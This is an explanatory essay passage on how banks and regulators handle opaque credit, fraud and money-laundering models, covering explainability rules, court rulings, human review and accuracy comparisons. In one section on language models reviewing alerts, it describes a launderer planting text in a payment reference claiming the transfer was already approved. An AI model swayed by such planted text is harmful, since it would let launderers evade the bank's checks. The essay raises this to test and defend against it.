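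The framework creates no new requirements, but it does consider explainability. According to The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework's sample method for rating risk considers whether a bank can trace an output to reasons good enough for an adverse action notice. The framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers.

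In April the OCC also said that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. The request was still only a plan in June, when CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* described examiners asking banks where they used AI in lending and sanctions screening, and it doesn't appear to have come out by the end of November 2026. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation made a separate request about examinations of banks' information technology, which FedScoop covered in *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

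### The UK, the EU, Canada and the Financial Stability Board

Regulators elsewhere expect both testing and some understanding of the model, but the balance varies. A September 2025 comparison of national guidelines by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reports that the UK's 2023 principles for banks treat a lack of explainability as one factor that makes a model complex. An opaque model is therefore likely to get a higher risk rating and more intensive checks. Under the principles, banks should also tell users about a model's strengths and limitations.

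Canada's regulator went further in a November 2023 draft guideline and expected validators to make sure that the people concerned could understand the model. Good test results alone would not meet that standard.

The European Banking Authority has suggested that banks balance performance against explainability by avoiding unnecessary complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite Dutch supervisors on a requirement that the estimates banks use to calculate their capital be "plausible and intuitive". The supervisors point out that an AI model may produce a counterintuitive estimate that is better than the traditional one. Most national guidance on models concerns these capital calculations, so it applies only loosely to fraud detection.

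The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, comes closer to the testing view. It consulted on a draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), in June and published the final version on 15 October 2026. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft as an international standard. The final version has 12 practices, four on firm-wide governance and eight on managing AI from first use to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

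InfoCom's Greek news report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) describes two recommendations in the final version that bear directly on black-box models. The first is that firms should test and monitor each use of AI according to its importance and risk. The second is that, where appropriate and feasible, they should choose more explainable systems or consider other controls to compensate. A bank could cite the option of compensating controls in favour of a well-tested black box, much as it could cite the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose.

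### Right for the wrong reason

A model can pass all these tests and still depend on a pattern that won't last. Suppose one gang commits half the frauds the model catches and always uses an outdated web browser. The model learns to treat that browser as a strong sign of fraud. It does well on September's payments because the gang is still active and using the same browser. When the gang changes browsers in November, the model misses most of the gang's payments and keeps blocking honest customers whose old phones run the outdated one.

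Supporters of testing can reply that better tests would have found the problem. The validators could have changed only the browser and checked whether the score changed, or measured the false positive rate among customers with old phones. But someone would first have had to suspect the browser, and a model with 1,000 inputs has too many possibilities to test by hand. Post-hoc explanations can help, because even an imperfect one may show the validators which inputs to test.

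The other reply is that monitoring limits the damage. If recall falls from 61% to 31%, the bank misses 300 more frauds a month. If disputes take six weeks to expose the fall, the bank misses 450 more before it can react, at a cost of $216,000, which is more than 14 months of the black box's advantage over the challenger. However, a readable challenger trained on the same data would probably learn the same pattern, and the bank would avoid the loss only if someone noticed the challenger's browser curve and flattened it in time.

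Reviewers who inspect models also make mistakes. If they remove every pattern that looks strange, they will remove some real ones, as the Dutch supervisors' point about counterintuitive estimates suggests. A plausible curve can also be wrong, and the best way to check either kind of pattern is to compare it with outcomes.

The value of testing a model's decisions against outcomes depends on how soon those outcomes are known. Card fraud is usually discovered within weeks, and a bank can quickly reverse a wrongly blocked payment. A mortgage lender may wait years for enough defaults to reveal a bad pattern, and in anti-money-laundering work the bank may never learn the outcome.

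## The case for human review and a right to challenge the decision

Even where outcomes arrive quickly, a lender can learn from testing how many applicants it wrongly refuses, but not which ones. It may know that four in five applicants with an estimated default risk of 20% would have repaid. One of them may have a high risk score only because a credit bureau mixed up her record with that of someone with the same name, and recalibrating the model won't help her.

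Supporters of human review argue that when a model rejects a loan applicant, someone with the authority to overturn the decision must look at her case. They add that she must be able to learn why the lender refused her and to answer those reasons, since she may be the only person who knows, for example, that missed payments on her record aren't hers.

This argument is strongest when the model's data are wrong or incomplete. A reviewer can correct a mixed-up record or consider a fact the model never received, such as a job the applicant started last week. A reviewer can do much less for an applicant whose record is accurate and complete. That applicant may be one of the four who would have repaid, but neither the applicant nor the lender can prove it in advance.

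Supervisors also see human review as a way to compensate for poor explanations. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite guidance for insurance supervisors that insurers should consider extra safeguards, including human oversight, when they can't adequately explain a highly complex model. Under the same guidance, a model that becomes unreliable in unexpected conditions should fail safely or pass cases to people. But an unexplained score gives a reviewer nothing specific to check, so the review is useful only if it brings in other evidence from the file or the customer.

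### Ways to check a decision

Many firms send human reviewers only the cases the model is least certain about. Stripe, for example, offers an option to queue payments scored from 65 to 74 for manual review. This saves time but misses cases where the model is confident but wrong. If a mixed-up credit record gives an applicant an estimated risk of 60%, no reviewer will see her case unless she complains.

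Escalation adds a second, more senior reviewer before the firm does something serious, such as closing an account. Suppose each reviewer wrongly suspects 10% of innocent customers and recognises 80% of guilty ones. If the two judge independently and both must agree, the firm will wrongly act against 1% of innocent customers but catch only 64% of guilty ones. If the senior reviewer reads the junior's conclusion first, their judgements are no longer independent, and the protection for innocent customers may be much weaker.

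A senior reviewer who sees only escalated cases can't find the ones a junior reviewer wrongly closed, so the firm still needs to recheck a random sample of closed cases.

In card fraud, the quickest check is to ask the customer. A bank can decline a payment, send a message asking whether she made it, and let her try again a minute later if she says yes. This takes almost no staff time and asks the person who knows the answer. It fails if a thief controls her phone, or if a fraudster has talked her into making the payment, because she will honestly confirm it.

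A firm can also use a second model to check the first, as the bank in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* did when it scored the alerts its rules had raised. The second model helps most when it uses different information. If two models learn from the same investigators' verdicts, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Sending each case to whoever errs less

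A firm can calculate which cases are worth a reviewer's time. Suppose an online shop can hold an order for an hour before shipping it. As in the earlier examples, wrongly blocking an order costs $20 and missing a fraud costs $480. A review costs $4, and reviewers miss 20% of frauds and wrongly block 5% of legitimate orders. If p is the probability of fraud, the average cost of sending an order to a reviewer is

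4 + p × 0.20 × 480 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 20.

The shop compares this with the cost of the cheaper automatic decision.

| Probability of fraud | Cheaper automatic decision | Its average cost | Average cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Approve | $2.40 | $5.48 |
| 2% | Approve | $9.60 | $6.90 |
| 4% | Either | $19.20 | $8.80 |
| 10% | Block | $18.00 | $14.50 |
| 30% | Block | $14.00 | $33.50 |

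Review is worthwhile for orders with a fraud probability between about 1.3% and 13%. Above that range, losses from the frauds reviewers miss would exceed the value of the legitimate orders they save. The range would shrink to between 2.1% and 5.8% if reviewers missed half the frauds instead of a fifth, and no order would be worth reviewing if they approved everything.

Reviewers may be much better at some kinds of case than at others, even when the model gives them the same score. Learning-to-defer methods take this into account. Developers collect past cases with the model's prediction, the reviewer's decision and the true outcome. They then train a system to predict, from the details of a new case, whether the model or the reviewer is likely to make the costlier mistakes. In some versions, they train the scoring model at the same time, focusing its training on the cases that won't go to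 a reviewer.

For example, the shop might receive two orders that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent. One is a gift going to another address. Reviewers are good at checking gift orders because they can phone the buyer. They miss 10% of the frauds and block 2% of the legitimate orders, so review costs about $9 on average, compared with $18 for blocking the order automatically. The other order is for digital vouchers, which leave little to check. Reviewers miss 60% of these frauds and block 10% of the legitimate orders, so review costs about $35. The system would send the gift order to a reviewer and block the voucher order.

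To learn this, the system needs reviewers' decisions on all kinds of cases. If reviewers have only seen cases with middling scores, their past decisions don't show how they would handle cases with high ones. The firm would have to send them a random sample of other cases first. Their error rates may also change once they receive only hard cases, or more cases than they have time for.

The method is harder to apply to money laundering detection. Since banks rarely learn who was guilty, developers would probably have to treat investigators' verdicts as correct. Investigators would then appear to make no mistakes, so the system could not identify the cases where the model is more accurate than they are.

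Learning to defer also can't replace a right to challenge a decision. It assigns each kind of case to the model or a human reviewer, depending on whose mistakes do less harm on average, and the woman with the mixed-up record may belong to a group assigned to the model. Supporters of human review would still let her ask for a person to look at her file.

### When a language model reviews the alerts

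The reviewer may be an AI system. *FAA Framework*, the paper on automating fraud investigations, proposes using language models to gather evidence on suspect card payments and write up the findings. Such a system could spend as long on the thousandth alert of the day as on the first. But if it also closes alerts, the bank has replaced the human check on one opaque model with a second opaque model, which someone also has to check.

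Suppose a language model closes 9,000 alerts in a month and staff reinvestigate 300 of them at random. Even if they find no mistakes, by a standard rule of thumb the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 90 wrongly closed alerts. The sample also excludes alerts the model passed on as suspicious, so staff need to check a sample of those too, to find innocent customers who were wrongly flagged.

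Reviewers should look at the account before they read the model's report. A fluent report can make a weak conclusion look well supported, and a reviewer who starts with the report may only confirm that it is internally consistent. Customers can also write some of the text the model processes. A launderer might write in a payment reference that the bank has already approved the transfer, so the bank should test whether such text changes the model's conclusion.

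These risks are another reason to have the language model only gather the evidence and leave the verdict to an investigator.

### Reasons for a refusal under US law

Under US law, a refused borrower has a right to reasons but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. The reasons in an adverse action notice must be specific and must be the principal ones, so a lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

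The reasons can still be brief. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is enough, even if she can't tell how many years she would have needed. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her get a free copy and dispute any errors. That may help the woman with the mixed-up record more than the reasons themselves.

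The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, in any aspect of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau said these lenders still had to give specific reasons, even if their models were too opaque to provide them. Circular 2023-03 added that lenders couldn't tick the closest reason on the government's sample form if it didn't reflect the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

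Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the bureau withdrew together, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*. The center adds that the bureau withdrew the documents because its policy was generally not to issue guidance, and that the bureau did not question the content of any of them in its notice.

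Lenders that use black-box models must still give specific reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the act and Regulation B, which the circulars interpreted. But lenders and applicants have lost the bureau's clearest statement that complexity is no defence, and a lender that gives vague reasons may now find it easier to argue that the law allows them.

### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

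Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions in three situations: when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

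The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, considered whether Article 22 can be avoided if one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a woman the court calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that its clients made the decisions.

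The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is too low. The EU court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no protection. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank generally couldn't because it didn't have the information.

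Under the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position can still produce credit scores if it relies on one of the three exceptions and provides the safeguards that go with it. The referring court seriously doubted whether German law supplied a valid exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

Adding a bank employee to the process may not take a score outside Article 22. If the employee refuses nearly everyone with a low score, the bank is still drawing strongly on the score. The court set no numerical limit, so it isn't clear how often staff would have to depart from the score before it stopped playing a determining role.

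The ruling also leaves a practical problem. Employees at the credit agency can correct a score, but only the bank can approve the loan, and its employees can't see how the agency calculated the score. A successful challenge may therefore require the agency to correct its record and send the bank a new score, and the bank to reconsider the application.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

The court considered what an explanation must contain in a case about a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her information that suggested her credit standing was very good. It said it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally.

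An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision because they thought the agency had met its duty to inform her. She went back to court, where an expert advised that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value.

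In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Giving her an algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. The agency must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

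The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed. A counterfactual could have helped her challenge the decision if, for example, it had shown that she would have passed with a different address. But it would not necessarily have revealed the contradiction between the good rating the agency described to her and the bad one the phone company acted on. She needed to see the actual profile to find that, and the court pointed out that her right of access to her own data covers the profile.

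The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't deny customers access in every case that involves a trade secret.

CK won an important principle, but more than five years after the Austrian court first found in her favour, she and the agency were still disputing what it had to tell her. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract, so people also need a cheap and quick way to use their right to challenge a decision.

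The EU may soon change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026), would stop the article from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text from April 2026 kept the prohibition (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026) but clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Lenders could then rely on the contract exception more easily, and human review would more often come after a refusal, at the applicant's request.

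The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The present Article 22 and both rulings apply until the two institutions adopt a change.

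### The EU AI Act and its exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act will add duties for the systems themselves. It classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust its output too much, overrule it and stop it. Lenders must assign this oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority.

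The act doesn't require a person to review every loan. When certain systems identify someone from their face or other physical features, it generally requires two people to confirm the match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit. A lender could meet the oversight duty by monitoring the model and stepping in when something looks wrong.

The lender will also have to tell a refused applicant that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about her. If she believes that a decision that significantly affects her has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she will be able to ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right may cover some refusals that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because the decision need not be fully automated.

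The duties for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, which gives lenders more time to prepare than the original act allowed. Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that the Parliament and the Council agreed on a new timetable for high-risk systems in May 2026. The deal also set fixed dates for the duty to inform people, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The EU adopted the change on 29 June, as Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reported.

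The AI Act's entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for systems used to detect financial fraud. An applicant refused a loan because a credit model scored her as a likely defaulter can therefore ask for an explanation under the act, but one refused because a fraud model flagged her application as fake may not be able to. Being wrongly suspected of fraud is arguably worse than being wrongly scored as a bad risk. The entry also doesn't cover a bank's anti-money-laundering model, because that model doesn't assess creditworthiness.

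The GDPR still covers fraud models despite the exception. Article 22 could apply if a bank automatically froze a customer's account for weeks, though a single declined card payment may not affect the customer significantly enough to qualify. According to the GDPR's preamble, a law can authorise automated decisions to monitor and prevent fraud, as long as there are suitable safeguards.

### Customers who can't learn the reasons

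The right to challenge is worth most when the customer knows what to answer. This varies widely among the three uses.

| | Refused loan | Blocked card payment | Money-laundering alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer could add | Corrected records, proof of income | Confirmation that she made the payment | Proof of where the money came from |
| When she can add it | After the refusal | Within minutes | Only if the bank asks |
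| What she usually learns | The main reasons | That the bank declined the payment | Nothing about any report |

Customers have only weak rights to an explanation when a card payment is blocked for suspected fraud. The fraud team has good reason not to explain exactly why it blocked the payment, since thieves could use the explanation to avoid the next block. Honest customers seldom need an explanation anyway, because they can usually resolve the problem quickly by confirming their identity and the payment.

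A customer suspected of money laundering may get neither reasons nor a remedy. US law keeps suspicious activity reports (SARs) secret from customers to stop launderers from moving their money or destroying evidence, and a right to see the reports would defeat that purpose. But the secrecy also applies when the customer is innocent. If the bank closes her account, it may refuse to say why in case the answer reveals a report, and she won't know that, for example, an inheritance from abroad triggered the alert.

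The secrecy rule protects the report and any information that would reveal it, but not the underlying facts. An investigator can still ask where a deposit came from, as banks often do for ordinary checks, and close the alert when the customer produces the will. The investigator has to ask before the bank decides, because the customer will have no chance to answer later. Asking may also alert a real launderer, so investigators will sometimes have reason not to.

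The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI or automated processing to decide whether to take on or keep a customer. The customer can also obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it. These rights do not cover reports of suspicion, so a customer who loses her account because of a report may get an explanation that leaves out the main reason.

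Someone outside the bank could review the evidence on a customer's behalf. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling already provides for this with trade secrets, which go to an authority or a court instead of the customer. A supervisor could similarly examine a sample of account closures with the reports attached, without showing customers the reports, and order banks to reopen accounts they had closed without good reason.

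### Whether review becomes a formality

Critics object that human review can't work at the volume these models handle. Suppose a lender refuses 2,000 applications a day and has seven reviewers working seven hours each. They can spend about a minute and a half on each refusal, which is barely enough time to open the file. Investigators who clear mostly false alerts have the same problem. The lender can then claim that a person approved every decision, even though nobody had time to consider them.

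Reviewers may also have a reason to agree with the model, and an opaque score makes it harder for them to disagree. If a reviewer overturns a refusal and the borrower defaults, the lender can trace the loss to that reviewer, but nobody will find out if the reviewer upholds the refusal of someone who would have repaid.

Supporters can reply that a right to challenge directs reviewers' attention to the people who need it. If 5% of refused applicants contest the decision, the same seven reviewers have almost half an hour for each case, and many of those applicants will bring information that the model lacked. When a reviewer upholds a challenge, the lender can also search for other applicants with the same error, so one complaint about a mixed-up record could lead to corrections for hundreds of people.

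Many people with good grounds to challenge a decision never do. In Michigan, the state reversed about 70% of the fraud findings in penalty cases that nobody had appealed. The lender should therefore also have its reviewers check a random sample of uncontested refusals. If they overturn 8% of the sample, roughly 8% of all uncontested refusals were probably wrong.

A lender can test whether its reviewers are checking applications properly. Each month, it could take 50 old applications, add a known mistake to each, such as another person's missed payments, and mix them into the reviewers' queue. Reviewers who find 45 of the mistakes are reading the files, but if they find only 10, the lender should give them fewer cases, better information or both. The lender could also have reviewers record their own view of an application before they see the model's score, and judge them on good loans refused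 as well as bad loans approved.

These measures cost money, so a lender that counts only its own losses may choose a nominal review instead. The SCHUFA ruling gives lenders and credit agencies in the EU some reason to avoid this, because a score that almost always determines the outcome is likely to count as an automated decision even if an employee signs the refusal.

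## How much accuracy an opaque model adds

Explaining, testing and reviewing a black-box model all cost money, and a bank has little reason to pay for them if an interpretable model makes equally good decisions.

The four views differ on how much accuracy an opaque model adds. Rudin expects opaque and readable models to be almost equally accurate when the data form a table of meaningful inputs. Supporters of post-hoc explanation think complex models find combinations of inputs that readable models miss, and so flag fewer innocent people. Supporters of testing make no general prediction and want developers to demonstrate the gain for each model, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would require for a waiver. The answer matters less to supporters of human review, since even a perfect algorithm can't use a fact that nobody gave it.

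### Reading a change in AUC

Most studies compare models by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots a model's recall against its false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A tiny rise in AUC can matter a great deal. A card issuer that never blocks more than 1% of legitimate payments uses only the first hundredth of the ROC curve. If a new model catches 60% of fraud throughout that range instead of 40%, the improvement adds 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.002 to AUC.

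A much larger rise in AUC can be worthless. If recall improves by five percentage points wherever the false positive rate is between 20% and 60%, AUC rises by 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02. But the issuer never sets its threshold to allow a false positive rate that high, so it blocks the same payments as before.

### The FICO challenge

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, released about 10,000 applications for home equity lines of credit. It challenged researchers to build an explainable model that used 23 inputs to predict which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. About half of them did.

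*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry from a Duke University team that included Rudin. The team first divided every input into ranges. Their model sorts the inputs into ten groups, such as late payments and length of credit history. A small scorecard turns each group into a risk estimate, and a final formula combines the ten estimates. The team also tested other algorithms with and without the ranges.

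| Model | AUC with original inputs | AUC with inputs cut into ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Duke team's readable model | – | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 0.771 | 0.801 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.782 | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Single decision tree | 0.757 | 0.771 |

The readable model's lead over XGBoost is too small to rule out chance. Preparing the inputs mattered more than choosing among the best algorithms. It added 0.030 to the AUC of logistic regression, perhaps partly because the original data used codes such as −9 for missing values, which a regression treats as very low numbers. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), the team's original account, also observes that most algorithms perform almost equally on such data after a little preparation.

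*AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an even simpler entry from IBM, a model consisting of two rules with three conditions each. It classified 72% of applicants correctly, compared with about 74% for the best model. But two rules only divide applicants into two groups, and a lender that charges by risk needs a finer ranking. When Chen and colleagues tested the same rule-learning method, it got 71% of cases right but had an AUC of only 0.621.

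The challenge is modest evidence for Rudin's position. The dataset was small, and FICO had already screened it for applicants at risk of default. One input, "External Risk Estimate", combined several markers of risk, so some of the pattern-finding was done before the entrants began. The judging also had little to do with predicting defaults. According to *AI Explainability 360*, FICO showed data scientists each model's explanations and scored how accurately and quickly they could guess its output.

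### Foundation models for tables

For years, boosted trees were the strongest black-box models for ordinary credit data. Gunnarsson and colleagues argued in 2021 that deep learning would help lenders more by letting them use new kinds of data, such as text, than by estimating risk from the usual tables.

A newer kind of neural network, the tabular foundation model, has changed the ranking. It trains in advance on a vast collection of tables, many of them artificial. A lender gives it a table of past borrowers with their outcomes, along with the new applicants, and it predicts the applicants' outcomes without adjusting its parameters. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 sets of loans. The foundation model TabPFN-3 came first with an average AUC of 0.764. CatBoost, the best boosted-tree program, reached 0.750,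 even though the researchers tuned its settings for each dataset and did not tune TabPFN-3.

The lead was largest when data were scarce. In further tests, Baesens and colleagues shrank the larger datasets and then removed defaulters until very few remained.

| AUC | 750 loans | 15% of borrowers default | 0.25% of borrowers default |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.700 | 0.783 | 0.718 |
| CatBoost | 0.677 | 0.770 | 0.683 |
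| Logistic regression | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.689 |

With 30,000 loans, TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost fell from 0.023 to 0.009. When defaults were rarest, logistic regression outperformed CatBoost, so a complex model isn't always more accurate.

The gap of 0.067 between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression in the middle column is a serious challenge to Rudin's argument. But the regression was a basic one that gave each numerical input a single weight, and the FICO data suggest that splitting inputs into ranges can close part of such a gap. The 33 methods also include no explainable boosting machine or similar additive model. The study therefore measures how far the newest black boxes have moved ahead of boosted trees, but not how far they are ahead of a good readable model.

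TabPFN-3 also underestimated the average default rate in all 14 datasets, by a mean of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender that refuses applicants with a predicted default risk above 10% would approve some people it meant to refuse until it corrected the model's probabilities. It is also harder to check why TabPFN-3 rates an applicant as risky. If it predicts a higher risk for people who move house often, a validator may be unable to tell whether that pattern comes from the lender's own borrowers or from the tables used to train the model.

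### Who gains from a better mortgage model

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) provides a closer comparison between readable and black-box models, using 9.4 million US mortgages made from 2009 to 2013. The models predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. A plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.8522. A second regression, which grouped credit score, income and loan size relative to home value into bands, reached 0.8569. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.8634.

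The banded regression, which people can still read, achieved about two-fifths of the forest's gain over the plain regression. An additive model with curves for every input and some pairwise terms might have come closer to the forest.

The remaining difference of 0.0065 can be converted into a number of borrowers if we assume that the scores of defaulters and of good borrowers follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose a lender wants to refuse 60% of the people who would default. Out of every million borrowers who would have repaid, it would wrongly refuse about 104,800 with the banded regression and 97,400 with the forest, so the black box would spare roughly 7,000. A hidden fault that caused the lender to refuse another 1% of good borrowers would more than cancel that benefit.

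Fuster and colleagues' simulation of a competitive mortgage market gives gains of a similar size. The simulation covers only people who had received a mortgage.

| | Accepted with logistic regression | Accepted with random forest | More people accepted per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 92.4% | 93.3% | 9,000 |
| White non-Hispanic | 90.3% | 91.1% | 8,000 |
| White Hispanic | 85.6% | 86.4% | 8,000 |
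| Black | 77.7% | 79.3% | 16,000 |

In the simulation, Black borrowers gained most in acceptances, but the gap between their interest rates and those of White non-Hispanic borrowers widened. Their average rate was 0.105 percentage points higher with logistic regression and 0.150 points higher with the random forest. On a $200,000 loan, the gap would grow from about $210 a year to $300. In an article for the economics site VoxEU, the same researchers conclude that machine learning helps disadvantaged groups get mortgages but has unequal effects on what they pay.

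More accurate predictions leave some borrowers worse off because they separate people whom a simpler model treats as equally risky. A simple model might give 100 borrowers a 2% risk each, while a better one finds that half have a 1% risk and half have a 3% risk. Those at 3% will pay more. Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were more likely to be among those who lost out. Adding race to the banded regression raised its AUC by only 0.0004, so the forest was not mainly inferring borrowers' race from their other data. The losses come from better prediction rather than opacity, so a more accurate readable model would create winners and losers in the same way.

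### Thin credit files

For some applicants, changing the algorithm makes little difference because their records contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used US credit reports for 50 million people to test a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, on mortgage applicants. Its AUC, a measure of how accurately it ranks applicants, was 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for the rest. To include people whom lenders had refused, they checked whether applicants later defaulted on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans.

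The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. That difference is 20 times the forest's advantage over the banded regression in the mortgage study.

Blattner and Nelson then tried to use better models to close the gap between groups. They trained a random forest and XGBoost on 219 facts from each credit report, and a logistic regression on 35 of them. They gave each group its own model, in case default had different causes in different groups, and they reweighted the data so that minority applicants counted as much as everyone else. None of this narrowed the gap noticeably, nor did adding records of payday loans. About half of the gap arose because minority and low-income applicants more often had short files, past defaults or only one kind of loan.

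Better information about borrowers might help where better algorithms didn't. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise for disadvantaged groups could cut the disparity in mortgage approvals by up to half. Foundation models have succeeded on datasets with few borrowers, but this doesn't show that they can make up for a thin credit file, which has few facts about the applicant however many other borrowers the lender has data on.

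Black boxes are easier to justify when they can use information that a scorecard leaves out. A model that reads a customer's bank transactions in order might recognise a reliable tenant who has never had a loan. Baesens and colleagues attribute the reported gains of PRAGMA, a foundation model for banking data, to its training on private records of transactions and other customer events. But if a bank compares such a model with a scorecard that uses only the credit report, the bank can't tell whether the gain came from the algorithm or the data. It should first add a summary of the same transactions to the scorecard, such as the number of months in which the customer paid rent on time.

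### False alerts in money laundering and fraud

A comparison of models that monitor for financial crime is useful when it counts the false alerts each model raises at the same recall. A model that raises fewer false alerts but also misses more launderers may simply have a higher alert threshold.

Andreescu and colleagues come close to such a comparison. They tested several models on 10,000 customer records, about one in ten of which had led to a suspicious activity report (SAR). Their precision and recall figures give the number of false alerts for every 1,000 customers with a SAR. The extra inputs in the table include rankings and running averages of customers' spending.

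| Model | Reported customers found, per 1,000 | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, basic inputs | 830 | 1,810 |
| Logistic regression, extra inputs | 835 | 1,240 |
| Single decision tree, extra inputs | 838 | 1,110 |
| Random forest, extra inputs | 994 | 1,470 |

The extra inputs cut the regression's false alerts by almost a third at nearly the same recall. Switching to a decision tree, which people can read if it is small, cut them by another tenth.

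The forest found many more of the reported customers, so its count of false alerts isn't directly comparable. Its results at a stricter threshold, where it found 367 customers and raised about 160 false alerts, allow a rough estimate. If a bank applied the strict threshold to a random quarter of customers and the looser one to the rest, it would find about 835 reported customers and raise about 1,140 false alerts, 8% fewer than the regression with the same inputs. A single threshold between the two would probably do better, but Andreescu and colleagues don't report results for one.

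Even this advantage is uncertain. When the researchers added artificial SAR cases to the training data, the same extra inputs made the forest worse, raising its false alerts from about 1,100 to 1,760. An 8% difference between algorithms means little when the results depend this much on how the data was prepared. SARs are also far rarer at an ordinary bank than in this data. If the test data had the same mix as the full set, the forest flagged about 17% of the customers who had not led to a report. At that rate, any bank would have more alerts than its investigators could handle.

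The much larger cuts that banks and vendors claim usually come from comparing a new model with old rules. The graph-based model's 80% cut, the cuts of 40 to 50% described to Redhead and the better alerts about money mules all came from such comparisons. These results suggest that machine learning can improve on rules, but they don't show that the improvement requires a black box. An explainable boosting machine trained on the same alerts might achieve most of it.

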